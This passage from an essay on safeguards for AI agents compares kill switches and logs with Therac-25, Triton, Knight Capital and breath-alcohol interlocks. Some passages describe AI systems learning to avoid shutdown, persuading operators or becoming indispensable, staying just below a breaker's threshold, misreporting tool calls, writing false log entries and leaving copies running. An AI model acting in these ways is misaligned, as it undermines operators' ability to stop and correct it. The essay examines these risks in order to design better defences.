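A machine can also learn to avoid its switch without reasoning about it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives an example from reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards by trial and error. A warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. A box from outside is now worth only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors. By shutting it down to keep it dry, its owner has accidentally taught it to avoid the more important job.

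Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if interruptions don't distort what it learns in the long run, so that it comes to act as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. They prove that Q-learning, a standard method, already has this property. When Q-learning updates its estimate of an action, it assumes that the best available action will follow, even if a person forced a different one. A related method called Sarsa uses the action that actually followed, so interruptions lower its estimates, but a small change to the method fixes this.

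The proofs for these two methods assume that the machine faces a limited set of situations, can reach each one from any other, and explores enough to try every action in each situation repeatedly. To allow this exploration, the designers must let some interruptions fail at first, although the failure rate falls towards zero. It is unclear whether the result extends to policy-search methods, which include the ones developers commonly use to train language models.

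The theory also assumes that the reward is correct and that the interruption takes effect. In the off-switch game, the machine should treat a press as evidence that its plan was bad, whereas a safely interruptible learner learns nothing from the press. That suits the warehouse, where the robot's task was fine and the weather was the problem. If people are pressing the button because the task is harmful, they must also correct the reward, or the robot will start again as soon as they let it.

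### Does a physical switch escape the problem?

Unlike the stop texts in KILLBENCH, a circuit breaker on the agent's server leaves the agent no way to refuse when someone uses it. A switch built into a chip might do the same. In the second merge, the machine would still do better by its own figures if it could get around the human, but it couldn't do so once someone reached for the breaker.

*Human Control* (2023) describes shutdown as a sequence in which the system first does something that can affect the human, the human then decides whether to order a shutdown, and the system decides whether to obey. A breaker removes only the system's final decision. Before the human decides, the system may have hidden a fault, persuaded the operator that everything is fine or become too useful to turn off. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) compares this to a crafty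 employee who uses legal technicalities or manipulation to prevent attempts to fire them. The employer still has the formal power to dismiss that employee.

This influence doesn't have to be deliberate. If the agent pays all the retailer's suppliers, the manager will hesitate to cut its power on the day payments are due. The operator's information is vulnerable too. Anyone who had used the July transcripts of OpenAI's agents to decide whether to halt them might have read some of the false entries. Logs that an agent can't alter therefore help to protect the switch, because its holder often relies on logs to decide whether to use it.

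*Human Control* also distinguishes between obeying a shutdown order and actually shutting down, which has to include stopping any other agents the system has started. Cutting the power to one server doesn't stop a copy on another, and in July OpenAI at first missed one version of its research model.

Soares and colleagues warn against relying on restraint alone, because a machine more intelligent than its makers might find a way around limits they thought were solid. They think it unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot". This is a good reason to keep working on the machine's incentives, but it hardly justifies leaving out the breaker, since nobody yet knows how to guarantee those incentives.

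An automatic trigger reduces the machine's influence over the person with the switch, because it works without anyone having to be convinced that there is a problem. Suppose a breaker trips whenever the retailer's agent deletes more than 100 records in a minute. The agent can't use persuasion to prevent this, but it might learn to stay just below the limit. Deleting 100,000 records would then take almost 17 hours, far longer than the 16 minutes the staff need to notice and stop it.

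## Therac-25 and the Triton attack: how interlocks are lost

An interlock protects people only while it is installed, switched on and working. The manufacturer of the Therac-25, a 1980s radiotherapy machine, left out hardware interlocks that an earlier model had, and the machine gave six patients massive overdoses of radiation. In the 2017 Triton attack, intruders gained access to the interlocks at a Saudi petrochemical plant, which someone had left open to reprogramming.

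### What the Therac-25 left to software

The Therac-25 treated tumours with either an electron beam or X-rays made from one. For electron treatment, magnets spread a weak beam over the treatment area. For X-ray treatment, a beam with about 100 times the current hit a target that converted it to X-rays, which a filter then weakened and evened out. The magnets, target and filter sat on a turntable that moved the right parts into the beam. In a third position, a mirror let the operator aim with ordinary light while the beam was off. The strong beam was dangerous whenever the turntable was not in the X-ray position.

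Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) and a French partner based the earlier Therac-20 on a machine that hospitals had already used without a computer. The Therac-20 kept mechanical interlocks and had separate circuits that monitored the spread of the beam. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that AECL relied more on software for these functions in the Therac-25 and decided not to duplicate all the hardware. One programmer wrote the software over several years.

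AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong mode at 4 in a billion but did not explain where the number came from.

### Six overdoses

AECL installed eleven of the machines. A typical single treatment is about 200 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation.

| Place and date | Estimated dose, in rads | What staff had to go on | Outcome |
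|---|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | 15,000–20,000 | The patient said it had burned her | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | 13,000–17,000 | Display read "no dose" | Serious hip injury; died of her cancer that November |
| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | Unknown | Striped burn on the hip | Surgery and minor disability |
| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | 16,500–25,000 | "Malfunction 54" and a low dose reading | Died five months later from the overdose |
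| Tyler, April 1986 | 4,000–25,000 in later tests | "Malfunction 54" again | Died three weeks later from the overdose |
| Yakima, January 1987 | 8,000–10,000 | Display showed only two small test exposures | Died in April from related complications |

The machine stopped itself in several of these cases. In the first Tyler accident, it paused and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manuals didn't explain. The display showed 6 units of radiation delivered out of the 202 requested. The operator pressed a single key to continue, as she usually did after a pause, and the machine fired again. The patient was getting up to find help, but the operator couldn't see or hear the patient because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

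She had good reason to think the pause was harmless. Her training had led her to believe that an overdose was virtually impossible, and the machine stopped so often for trivial reasons that a stop for a serious fault looked routine. At another clinic, a therapist reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days.

The Therac-25 also had an automatic cut-off, which needed three high readings in a row and took 0.3 seconds to act. At Tyler, the patients received their overdoses before it acted. A kill switch that takes 16 minutes to act fails in the same way when a deletion takes nine seconds.

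### An edit within eight seconds

Leveson and Turner reconstruct the fault behind the Tyler accidents from AECL's description to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA):

1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, filled in the other entries and moved to the bottom of the screen. The software treated the prescription as complete and loaded the beam settings for X-rays.
2. It then began to set the magnets that bend the beam, which took about eight seconds.
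3. Within those eight seconds, the operator went back, changed "x" to "e" for electrons, and returned to the bottom of the screen.
4. The software should have noticed the edit and started again. But it cleared a flag too early, so it looked for edits only during the first part of the wait.
5. A separate routine did read the new entry and moved the turntable to the position for electrons.
6. The screen showed the corrected prescription and "beam ready". When the operator started the treatment, the machine combined beam settings for X-rays with a turntable set for electrons.

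Slower typists never triggered the fault. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day after the first Tyler accident and could not reproduce it.

### A counter that returned to zero

A different fault caused the second Yakima accident. After aiming with the mirror in place, the operator pressed a "set" button to move the turntable into position for treatment. While the machine waited for this, its software ran a set-up routine several hundred times.

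The routine added 1 to a counter on each pass. If the counter was not zero, the software checked the turntable before allowing the beam. But the counter was a single byte, which can hold only 0 to 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass, and the software skipped the check. Leveson and Turner explain that the operator pressed "set" at exactly that moment. The beam came on at full strength with the mirror still in its path.

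Testing can easily miss an error like this. If each trial had an independent 1 in 256 chance of exposing it, 100 trials would miss it about two times in three. AECL fixed the error by having the software write a fixed nonzero number on each pass instead of counting.

### Blown fuses in Chicago

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, checked whether his centre's Therac-20 had the same problem. He had noticed that its fuses blew and its breakers tripped whenever a new class of students began using it, sometimes three times a week and then not again for months. The students made unusual mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways, and Borger found that certain sequences of edits triggered the software error that had caused the Tyler overdoses.

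On the Therac-20, the error was only a nuisance, because the separate circuits kept the beam from turning on. Two related machines had the same fault, and the one with independent hardware hurt nobody. Accidents rarely allow such a clear comparison. Borger's discovery concerns only the editing fault, so it is weaker evidence about what the older hardware would have done in the second Yakima accident.

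The circuits worked because they did not depend on the computer's report of its own settings. In the Therac-25, the same software positioned the turntable, checked the position and reported no problem to the operator, so one mistake could affect all three steps. The retailer would repeat this design if its gate relied on the agent's description of a tool call. The gate needs to count the records itself, because the agent could report that it is deleting 3 records when the call deletes 100,000.

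The Therac-20's interlocks also hid the software error for years. AECL had reused some of the Therac-20's routines in the Therac-25, and its quality assurance manager apparently didn't know this. Leveson and Turner warn against assuming that heavily used software is safe to reuse. The Therac-20's good record was partly due to its hardware. If somebody had logged the blown fuses along with what the students had typed, AECL might have found the error before it hurt anyone. Companies that run gates should read the record of denied calls for the same reason.

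### What nobody could look up

The hospital in Marietta had disabled the printout of treatment data, so it had no paper record of what the machine had delivered. The hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the Therac-25 could produce an electron beam without spreading it, and AECL's engineers told him three days later that this was impossible.

At Hamilton, AECL suspected a faulty switch on the turntable but couldn't reproduce the failure. It replaced the design anyway and claimed the machine was at least 100,000 times safer. Three months after AECL modified Yakima's machine, a patient there developed a striped burn. The staff discounted an overdose partly because of AECL's safety claim. By the time they realised the burn was abnormal, they had thrown away the slotted trays that might have explained the stripes. AECL told them that the machine could not have caused the injury and that there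 were apparently no similar cases.

Tyler's physicist said he received the same assurance in March 1986. By then AECL knew about Hamilton, Yakima had reported its suspicions, and the Marietta patient had sued. Better logs would have helped, but AECL also needed someone to compare the reports it already had. US rules required manufacturers to report serious injuries, but hospitals had no such duty until 1990.

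Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that the accidents were never officially investigated. Nobody can now establish which software errors caused the first three. An FDA official thought Hamilton's overdose probably had the same cause as the second Yakima overdose. If he was right, a record of the turntable's position at Hamilton in July 1985 might have exposed the counter error 18 months before it killed a patient.

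A log of only the dose readings could have made things worse, because it would have recorded an underdose. The instruments that measured the dose read low when the beam was that intense. A log is useful as evidence only if its measurements stay accurate during a severe malfunction.

After the second accident at Tyler, the operator's memory of exactly what she had typed served in place of a log. She and the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, repeated the keystrokes until they could produce Malfunction 54, and Hager discovered that the error depended on typing quickly. When hospitals later asked AECL for a printed audit trail, the company replied that the computer didn't have enough memory.

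### Putting the hardware back

AECL had several chances to restore independent protection earlier. In September 1985, a consultant hired after the Hamilton accident recommended a separate system to verify the turntable's position, and Canada's radiation regulator asked for one in November. AECL did not install one. The regulator also wanted certain malfunctions to end the treatment, which would have removed the one-key restart. AECL instead reduced the number of permitted restarts from five to three.

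After the second Tyler accident, AECL told hospitals to remove the cap from the key used for editing and tape its contacts open. This was effectively a crude interlock that blocked the known route to the overdose but did nothing about the counter. AECL's quality assurance manager later said that the wider changes planned after Tyler would have prevented the second Yakima accident, but nobody had installed them in the nine months between.

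In February 1987, the American and Canadian authorities had AECL advise hospitals to stop using the Therac-25 for routine treatment. The final repair plan that July included a circuit, independent of the software, that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse. The changes also prevented the beam from coming on with the mirror in place or the turntable between positions. A new sensor let operators see where the turntable was, and any problem with the dose measurement ended the treatment.

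Leveson and Turner quote an FDA official, Ed Miller, who could not be certain that every dangerous software error had been found but was confident that the new hardware and software protections would prevent catastrophic results. The main advantage of an independent interlock is that it can stop the consequences of a mistake nobody has discovered.

Leveson and Turner blame the accidents on AECL's failure to follow up reports and its unrealistic estimates of risk, as well as on software. But they firmly advise designers to keep the standard hardware interlocks when adding computer control. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson reported in *The Therac-25* that companies still often replaced hardware protections with software, or kept the hardware but let software control it.

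### Triton and the key

A chemical plant's ordinary control system keeps temperatures and pressures within their normal range. A safety instrumented system adds another layer of protection. It consists of sensors, controllers and devices such as shut-off valves, and it shuts down all or part of the process if a reading indicates danger. Its controllers are computers that engineers can reprogram when the plant changes, so intruders could reprogram them too.

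According to the FBI, attackers used malicious software called Triton against the safety controllers of a Middle Eastern petrochemical plant in June and August 2017. The plant shut down both times. The June shutdown was blamed on a mechanical problem with the safety system, and the plant restarted. The August shutdown led to the investigation that found Triton. The US government attributes the software to a Russian state research institute.

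The security firm FireEye, quoted in CircleID's *Triton Cyberattack Causes Disruption to Critical Infrastructure* (2017), reported that the attackers had reached the workstation engineers used to program the controllers. While the attackers tried to change the controllers' programs, some controllers entered a failed safe state and shut the process down. In a passage quoted by Security Affairs, FireEye judged with moderate confidence that the attackers wanted the ability to cause physical damage and had stopped the plant by accident.

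The Triton attack injured no one. The plant lost production, which money can cover, unlike the injuries from the Therac-25. The fail-safe design didn't keep the intruders out, but it shut the plant down when they made a mistake. A more skilful attack might have left the controllers appearing to work but unable to respond to an emergency.

After the June shutdown, the plant's staff had to decide whether it was safe to start again, as the Therac-25's operators did after a pause. A block doesn't show whether restarting is safe, so somebody has to find out why it acted, using records from the controllers and the computers connected to them. Restarting without the right explanation left the plant exposed for another two months.

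The controllers also had a physical key, which had to be in the "program" position rather than "run" for engineers to change their programs. Someone had left it in "program" while the plant was operating. SecurityWeek reports that Schneider Electric, which made the controllers, said Triton could deliver its payload only in that position. Schneider had an interest in drawing attention to its customers' settings, and analysts later found that the attack had also exploited a previously unknown flaw in the controllers. Even so, turning a key is an easy precaution. Staff may have left it in "program" so that they could make changes without walking to the controller.

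The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advised plants to remove the key, store it securely and display an alarm whenever the switch was in the "program" position. The alarm adds the switch's position to the safety system's records, where someone can see it before an attack. The problem persists. In a 2026 alert, the US cybersecurity agency CISA told users of another manufacturer's industrial controllers to put the physical switch in the "run" position.

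Logs can also give early warning if an attack takes long enough. CERT-EU (2019) relays a report that the same attackers spent almost a year in a second facility's networks before they reached its safety workstation. Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident* points out that even if nobody notices an attack, separate mechanical safety systems limit the damage an intruder can do through a controller. For example, a spring-loaded relief valve opens when the pressure is high enough, regardless of any computer's commands. It protects a plant much as the Therac-20's circuits protected patients.

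### One demand in 230

An interlock may go unused for years, and it can break during that time without any visible sign. A shut-off valve that has rusted open looks the same as one that works. Engineers therefore measure an interlock's reliability by its average probability of failure on demand, the chance that it won't work when a dangerous condition occurs.

Suppose a single valve develops hidden failures at a rate of λ per hour, and engineers test it every T hours and repair any fault they find. Just after a test, the chance that it has failed is zero. This rises almost steadily to about λT just before the next test, so the average is half of that:

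**average probability of failure on demand ≈ λT / 2**

With one hidden failure per million hours and a test every year (8,760 hours), the valve's average probability of failing when needed is 0.000001 × 8,760 / 2, or about 0.0044. That is roughly one failure in 230 demands.

Industry groups these probabilities into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. SIL 1 covers probabilities from 0.1 down to 0.01, and each higher level is ten times stricter, so SIL 4 runs from 0.0001 down to 0.00001. A system also has to meet requirements for its design and development, so a good number alone doesn't qualify it. The same valve falls into different bands depending on how often someone tests it:

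| Test interval | Average probability of failure on demand | About one demand in | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.00037 | 2,700 | SIL 3 |
| One year | 0.0044 | 230 | SIL 2 |
| Ten years | 0.044 | 23 | SIL 1 |

If a plant claims to test a valve yearly but has skipped the test for ten years, the valve's risk of failure is ten times what the paperwork implies. Calculating that risk therefore depends on records of when each test took place and what it found, and the failure rate also comes from past records. An inspector still needs to watch some tests, because a technician can sign a form without testing the valve.

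Someone also has to record when the interlock is disconnected. Suppose engineers bypass the valve for a week each year while the plant keeps running. That adds about 0.019 to the average probability that the valve is unavailable, so it would fail to respond to one demand in 43. The bypass adds over four times as much to that probability as all the hidden failures together. A controller with its key in the wrong position for months could be far less reliable than its SIL suggests, even if every component works.

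Independence has an equally large effect, because a second safeguard adds much less protection if it can fail for the same reason as the first. If two identical valves fail independently and either can stop the process, the chance that both have failed is the average of (λt)² over the year, or (λT)²/3, which is about one demand in 39,000. If 5% of failures disable both valves at once, for instance because they share a power supply, the chance rises to about one in 4,100.

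### Why these numbers don't fit an AI gate

The formula describes parts that wear out or break at random, and software does neither. The Therac-25's counter had the same error from the start, and the error caused harm only when an operator pressed a button at the wrong moment. No yearly test would have restored the software to good condition, because the error had always been there. AECL's estimate of 4 in a billion was worthless because it left out this kind of error.

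A gate that has to judge meaning is even harder to measure. Engineers can test a valve at its pressure limit, but whether an email reveals a confidential plan depends on its wording, its recipient and what that person already knows. A gate might catch 99.9% of such emails in one test but only 60% when the company starts working in another language, so no single failure rate applies everywhere.

An adversary also chooses when and how to test the gate. The restrictive policy withstood all 879 attempts in the bounty on Uchibeke's gate, but a better attacker may find a method that none of them used, and that method may work every time. If the attempts had been a random sample of all future attacks, they would show with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1 in 290 attacks would succeed, which is within the range for SIL 2.

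The figures for industrial interlocks also assume that failures and dangerous conditions occur independently. If a plant needs its shut-off valve once every ten years and the valve fails one time in 230, an unprotected emergency should happen about once in 2,300 years. But attackers like those behind Triton could disable the protection and then cause the emergency themselves, so this estimate is almost useless for judging the risk of an attack. The same would be true of a failure rate for an off-switch built into an AI chip if someone tampered with the switch.

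Regular testing can still show whether a gate is switched on. Suppose software updates accidentally disconnect the retailer's gate about once a year. If the retailer sends the gate a forbidden call aimed at a dummy database every hour, and repairs any fault immediately, each disconnection will last half an hour on average. The chance that the gate is off when a harmful call arrives by accident is then about 1 in 17,500. With monthly tests, the chance is 1 in 24. The test is easy to run and doesn't require anyone to judge what a call means, but it can't show whether the gate will detect a harmful call that nobody has thought to test.

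## Share trading and drink-driving: blocks and records used together

How well a block works depends partly on what it has to check. Share trading and drink-driving enforcement both use blocks that only compare a number with a limit, and they also keep detailed records. US stockbrokers must check orders against fixed limits before sending them to an exchange, and many Americans convicted of drink-driving must breathe into an alcohol sensor before their car will start.

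### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In 2012, the broker Knight Capital carried out about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. On 1 August, SMARS began sending orders that no customer had asked for. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, investigated, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

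The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Originally, a counter stopped Power Peg from sending more orders once it had completed a customer's request. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked properly.

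In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July, Knight installed the code in stages on the eight SMARS servers, but a technician missed one. Nobody noticed, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check.

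The morning of 1 August went as follows:

- **8:01 a.m.** Some early orders produce errors, and Knight's systems start emailing staff about them. The emails mention SMARS and "Power Peg disabled". Staff receive 97 of them before the market opens but don't act on them. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and people generally didn't read them.
- **9:30 a.m.** The market opens. Seven servers handle the new orders correctly. The eighth runs Power Peg, which keeps sending orders after it has completed the customers' requests.
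- **From the opening.** Senior staff see unusually large holdings building up in one of Knight's accounts but can't quickly tell where they come from.
- **Over the next 45 minutes.** Technology staff look for the fault while SMARS goes on trading. In one attempt to fix it, they remove the new code from the seven working servers, which then start running Power Peg too.
- **About 10:15 a.m.** Knight stops the orders.

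By then, SMARS had turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades covering 397 million shares. Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and owed about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. It could exit these positions only by trading again, and it lost more than $460 million. Other investors had also traded at distorted prices. In 37 of the stocks, Knight did more than half of the trading while the price moved by over 10%. Some investors gained from this and others lost, and those gains and losses would have been very hard to undo exactly.

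Knight had 89 minutes between the first email and the market opening at 9:30, probably long enough to find the missed server or keep SMARS offline. After the opening, Knight fell far short of the timing condition because SMARS was making about 1,500 trades a second. Staff noticed the problem quickly but tried to diagnose it with SMARS still connected, and Knight had no guidance on when to disconnect it. Disconnecting it would have delayed customers' orders, but Knight was losing an average of $10 million a minute.

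### Limits that could not stop an order

A rule meant to prevent this kind of accident was already in force. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced rule 15c3-5, which applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange. Their controls must be reasonably designed to block three kinds of order before it reaches the market:

- an order that would take a customer or the broker over a pre-set credit or capital limit,
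- an order that exceeds suitable limits on price or size, either alone or together with others sent over a short period,
- an order that appears to be a duplicate.

A computer can check all of these without knowing why anyone wants to trade. Knight had several controls, but none was both in the right place and able to stop an order.

| Control | Where it was | Why it didn't stop the orders |
|---|---|---|
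| Checks for mistaken orders | Before SMARS | The 212 customer orders were genuine, and the fault came later |
| Price limit of 9.5% from the market's best price | In SMARS | It didn't cover orders received before the opening for the opening auction |
| $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected | After the trades | Knight hadn't linked it to anything that could block an order |
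| PMON, a monitoring tool | After the trades | It sent no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy |
| Automatic shutdown after losses | In one trading group | It covered only some of that group's strategies |

The $2 million limit could have been the most useful of these. Knight built up about $6.65 billion of positions in 45 minutes, an average of $2.5 million a second, so an automatic block at $2 million would have acted within about a second. A limit that low might have caused too many false stops, but at the same average rate, a $100 million limit would have halted SMARS after about 41 seconds. If losses grew in proportion to the positions, Knight would then have lost about $7 million instead of $460 million.

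The SEC also suggests comparing the orders that left SMARS with those that entered it. SMARS made almost 19,000 trades for each of the 212 customer orders. A separate program could have added up the shares in the outgoing orders and blocked any beyond what customers had requested, even if its programmers didn't know Power Peg existed.

A program like this is a software interlock. It needs its own count of the orders, a position between SMARS and the exchanges, and the ability to refuse an order, but it doesn't need mechanical parts. Power Peg's original counter didn't meet these requirements because it was part of the program it was supposed to limit. As with the Therac-25, a change to the software could remove the protection without anyone noticing.

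### Reviews that missed the gap

Rule 15c3-5 also requires brokers to keep a written description of their controls, review them regularly, and have the chief executive certify them every year. Knight did all of this badly. Its first review mainly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, so the staff never considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The written description was incomplete and partly wrong, and later reviewers had to correct it before they could assess anything.

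Knight had also received a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to offer prices in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. The company changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. Five months later, the chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but not that its controls complied. The SEC accepts that the omission was a drafting error.

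Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) describes as its first enforcement action under the rule. An auditor would have learned more by asking Knight to demonstrate that its controls blocked a forbidden order than by reading its description of them.

### What the Consolidated Audit Trail is for

Three weeks before Knight's accident, the SEC had voted to require the Consolidated Audit Trail, a central database of orders in US-listed shares and options. It follows each order from the customer through any changes, transfers and cancellations to the final trade. After share prices plunged and recovered within minutes in May 2010, regulators had needed months to reconstruct what happened from separate sets of records.

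Even if the database had existed in August 2012, it would not have stopped Knight, because brokers generally have until 8 a.m. on the next trading day to report their orders. That deadline would have come almost 22 hours after SMARS stopped. The record would have helped investigators afterwards, for instance by identifying the investors who had traded with Knight at distorted prices.

Trading records are more useful than limits on order size against deliberate manipulation. A trader can place large orders that they plan to cancel, so that other people misjudge demand and the price moves. Every order may be within the broker's limits, and the trader can spread them across several exchanges. An investigator needs the sequence of orders and cancellations to see the pattern, and usually needs other evidence to prove the trader's intent.

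### A breath test before the engine starts

Designers of drink-driving interlocks also had to choose what to measure. Some early prototypes tested the driver's reaction time, according to Elder, Voas and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of Ignition Interlocks for Preventing Alcohol-Impaired Driving and Alcohol-Related Crashes*. People's reactions vary so much that these devices produced many false stops, so designers turned to breath alcohol, even though reaction time seems more directly linked to crashes. The first breath-alcohol interlock appeared in 1970.

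A modern interlock keeps the car from starting if the driver's estimated blood alcohol is above a set level, usually 0.02% to 0.04%. The usual US legal limit is 0.08%. Designers had to add features to prevent cheating. The driver must hum while blowing, which takes practice and makes it harder for an untrained person to take the test instead. Sensors detect filtered air and breaths that are too small. The device also requires further tests at random during the journey, so a driver can't start the car sober and then drink.

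The interlock also logs every test. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, says probation officers can use this log to monitor a driver. Drivers typically take the car in for service every 30 days, when staff can download the log and check it for failed tests and tampering.

### Repeat offending, with and without the device

Elder and colleagues reviewed 15 studies, 11 from an earlier review and four published later, up to December 2007. They couldn't observe drink-driving directly, so they used re-arrests as the measure. Most of the studies compared drivers who had an interlock with drivers whose licence was suspended. A relative rate of 0.25 means drivers with an interlock were re-arrested a quarter as often as the comparison group, and 1 means no difference.

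| Evidence | Relative rate with the device in the car | Relative rate after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Median of nine non-randomised studies | 0.25 | 0.93 |
| Randomised trial | 0.36 | 1.33 |
| New Mexico, repeat offenders | 0.35 | 0.91 |
| New Mexico, first-time offenders | 0.39 | 0.82 |

The differences after removal were small or uncertain. In the randomised trial, for example, the true value could plausibly have been from 0.72 to 2.46.

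Selection could explain some of the benefit, because most of the drivers had a choice between an interlock and a suspended licence. Those who chose the interlock tended to be older and have higher incomes, though in some studies they also had more offences or more serious ones. Elder and colleagues give two reasons to think selection was not the main cause. The randomised trial found a similar effect, even though only 64% of the interlock group had the device fitted. In the other studies, re-arrests among drivers with interlocks rose sharply after the devices were removed.

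These arguments are convincing about selection, but they don't separate the effect of the block from that of the record. When the device is removed, the monthly inspections and the log end too, and Elder and colleagues think this supervision may itself reduce offending. The studies are strong evidence for the combination, but they can't show how well an unmonitored interlock would work.

### Using the log to change behaviour

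Some programmes use the log to decide who needs treatment. Florida required drivers to have alcohol treatment after three violations, each of them two blocked starts within four hours. *Ignition Interlock Devices for all DUI Offenders* (2025), an advocacy group's summary, reports that reoffending after interlock removal was 32% lower than in a comparison group.

A Dutch programme combined at least two years of the interlock with education and feedback on breath tests. Blom's February 2026 thesis, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of an Alcohol Ignition Interlock Program*, found that reoffending was extremely rare while drivers had the device, and about ten times as common among those who chose a five-year licence suspension. In the longer term, reoffending was more than 50% lower among participants than among comparable offenders who had received only criminal sanctions. These were not randomised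 trials, so some selection bias may remain. The programme had no significant long-term benefit for people who had first been in trouble with the law before they were 16.

The older finding that the benefit disappears once the interlock is removed therefore doesn't hold for every programme. WSIPP, a public policy institute in Washington State, combined studies of repeat offenders and found that the effect shrank by 38% after removal. Some programmes probably get better long-term results because the interlock prevents drink-driving while it is installed and its log helps staff identify drivers who need help to avoid drink-driving later.

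The log can also determine when the interlock is removed. The Colorado Department of Transportation's *Study finds ignition interlock compliance-based removal laws help reduce drunk driving* describes research suggesting that such laws can reduce repeat offences. Elder and colleagues recommend requiring several months without a failed test before removal. They also recommend requiring drivers to show that they are still using the car, because otherwise they could pass by leaving it parked.

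### From re-arrests to fatal crashes

Fewer re-arrests don't necessarily mean fewer crashes. In Quebec, first-time offenders with interlocks had about 3.6 times as many crashes as those with suspended licences, and repeat offenders had about 2.2 times as many. Neither interlock group had significantly more single-vehicle crashes at night, which researchers use as a sign of drink-driving. People with interlocks probably crashed more because they could legally drive when sober, and so drove more. In California, drivers with interlocks also crashed more than suspended drivers, but about as often as the general public.

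Teoh, Fell and colleagues (2021), in *State alcohol ignition interlock laws and fatal crashes*, examined the effect of state laws from 2001 to 2019. They compared the number of drivers at or above the 0.08% limit in fatal crashes with the number of drivers in fatal crashes where nobody was impaired. This helps account for changes in traffic, speed limits and car safety, which affect both groups. They excluded California because its rules varied by county.

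Laws requiring interlocks for all offenders were associated with 26% fewer impaired drivers in fatal crashes than having no interlock law. The figure was 20% for laws covering repeat offenders and those with high alcohol readings, and 9% for laws covering only repeat offenders.

These estimates depend heavily on the statistical model. In 2019, states with laws covering all offenders had 32 impaired drivers for every 100 drivers in the comparison group, while states without a law had 29. The benefit appears only after the model adjusts for other differences, such as each state's usual level of drink-driving. Two earlier national studies that Teoh and colleagues cite found smaller effects. One reported 15% fewer alcohol-related deaths in states that covered all offenders, and the other found a 7% fall in fatal crashes involving a driver over the limit.

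A rough calculation suggests that the devices alone could not have produced a 26% reduction. Elder and colleagues report that at most about 40% of drinking drivers who die in crashes have an earlier offence. Suppose the same is true of all impaired drivers in fatal crashes, a quarter of those with an earlier offence have an interlock, and the device prevents three quarters of their drink-driving. The reduction would then be

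**0.40 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 7.5%**

Even this is generous, because many earlier offences happened long ago. The rest might come from deterrence, if people drink less before driving because they don't want to pay for an interlock. Teoh and colleagues consider this possible but didn't test it. The rest could also come from differences between states that their model missed.

### Another car, another breath

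The simplest way around an interlock is to drive a different car. *Enhancing the Use of Vehicle Alcohol Interlocks With Emerging Technology* describes a New Mexico sample in which police rearrested only about 2.5% of interlock users. Of those rearrested, 76% (1.9% of all users) were arrested for drink-driving in a vehicle without the device, so even a perfect interlock would not have prevented most of the re-arrests. However, Elder and colleagues cite evidence that having another vehicle available didn't greatly reduce the device's effectiveness.

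The device's log can also show whether someone is leaving the fitted car parked and driving another, according to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database. Inspectors can check the mileage too, although it is unclear what anyone does with their reports. A camera can identify a driver who has a sober relative blow into the device. In the programmes that Elder and colleagues reviewed, evidence of tampering often went unread until the next service, up to a month later.

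Many offenders avoid interlocks. Elder and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of eligible drivers generally entered a programme, partly because they could claim to have no car. In one study, about two thirds chose an interlock when the alternative was electronically monitored home arrest. *State laws mandating interlocks for all DUI offenders save lives*, from the insurer-funded IIHS, reports that as Washington State tightened its rules, installations rose and reoffending fell, but prosecutors and courts also reduced more charges to offences that didn't require an interlock.

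Breath sensors can also make mistakes. NHTSA's specifications include tests with cigarette smoke, acetone, extreme temperatures and radio interference. They also cover an emergency override, which could help a sober driver whose device has failed but also gives a drunk driver a way to start the car. Recording each use of the override makes it easier to catch people who abuse it.

Without the log, nobody would know how often the interlock stops a car from starting. eDriving's *Ignition Interlocks Prevent More Than 5.7 Million Attempts by Alcohol-Impaired Drivers* cites a count by the campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving of more than 336,000 blocked attempts in 2025 by drivers with a blood alcohol level of 0.08% or higher. One person may try several times and then take another car, so the count isn't the number of drunken journeys prevented.

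### Blocks on things that can be measured

The trading limits and the breath test have similar strengths and weaknesses.

| | Order limits | Breath-alcohol interlock |
|---|---|---|
| What the block measures | Price, size and running total | Alcohol in the breath |
| Harm it lets through | A foolish or manipulative order within the limits | Dangerous driving by someone sober |
| Main way around it | A system that sends orders without passing the check | Another car |
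| What the record adds | Patterns across exchanges and over time | Failed tests, tampering and signs of a second car |

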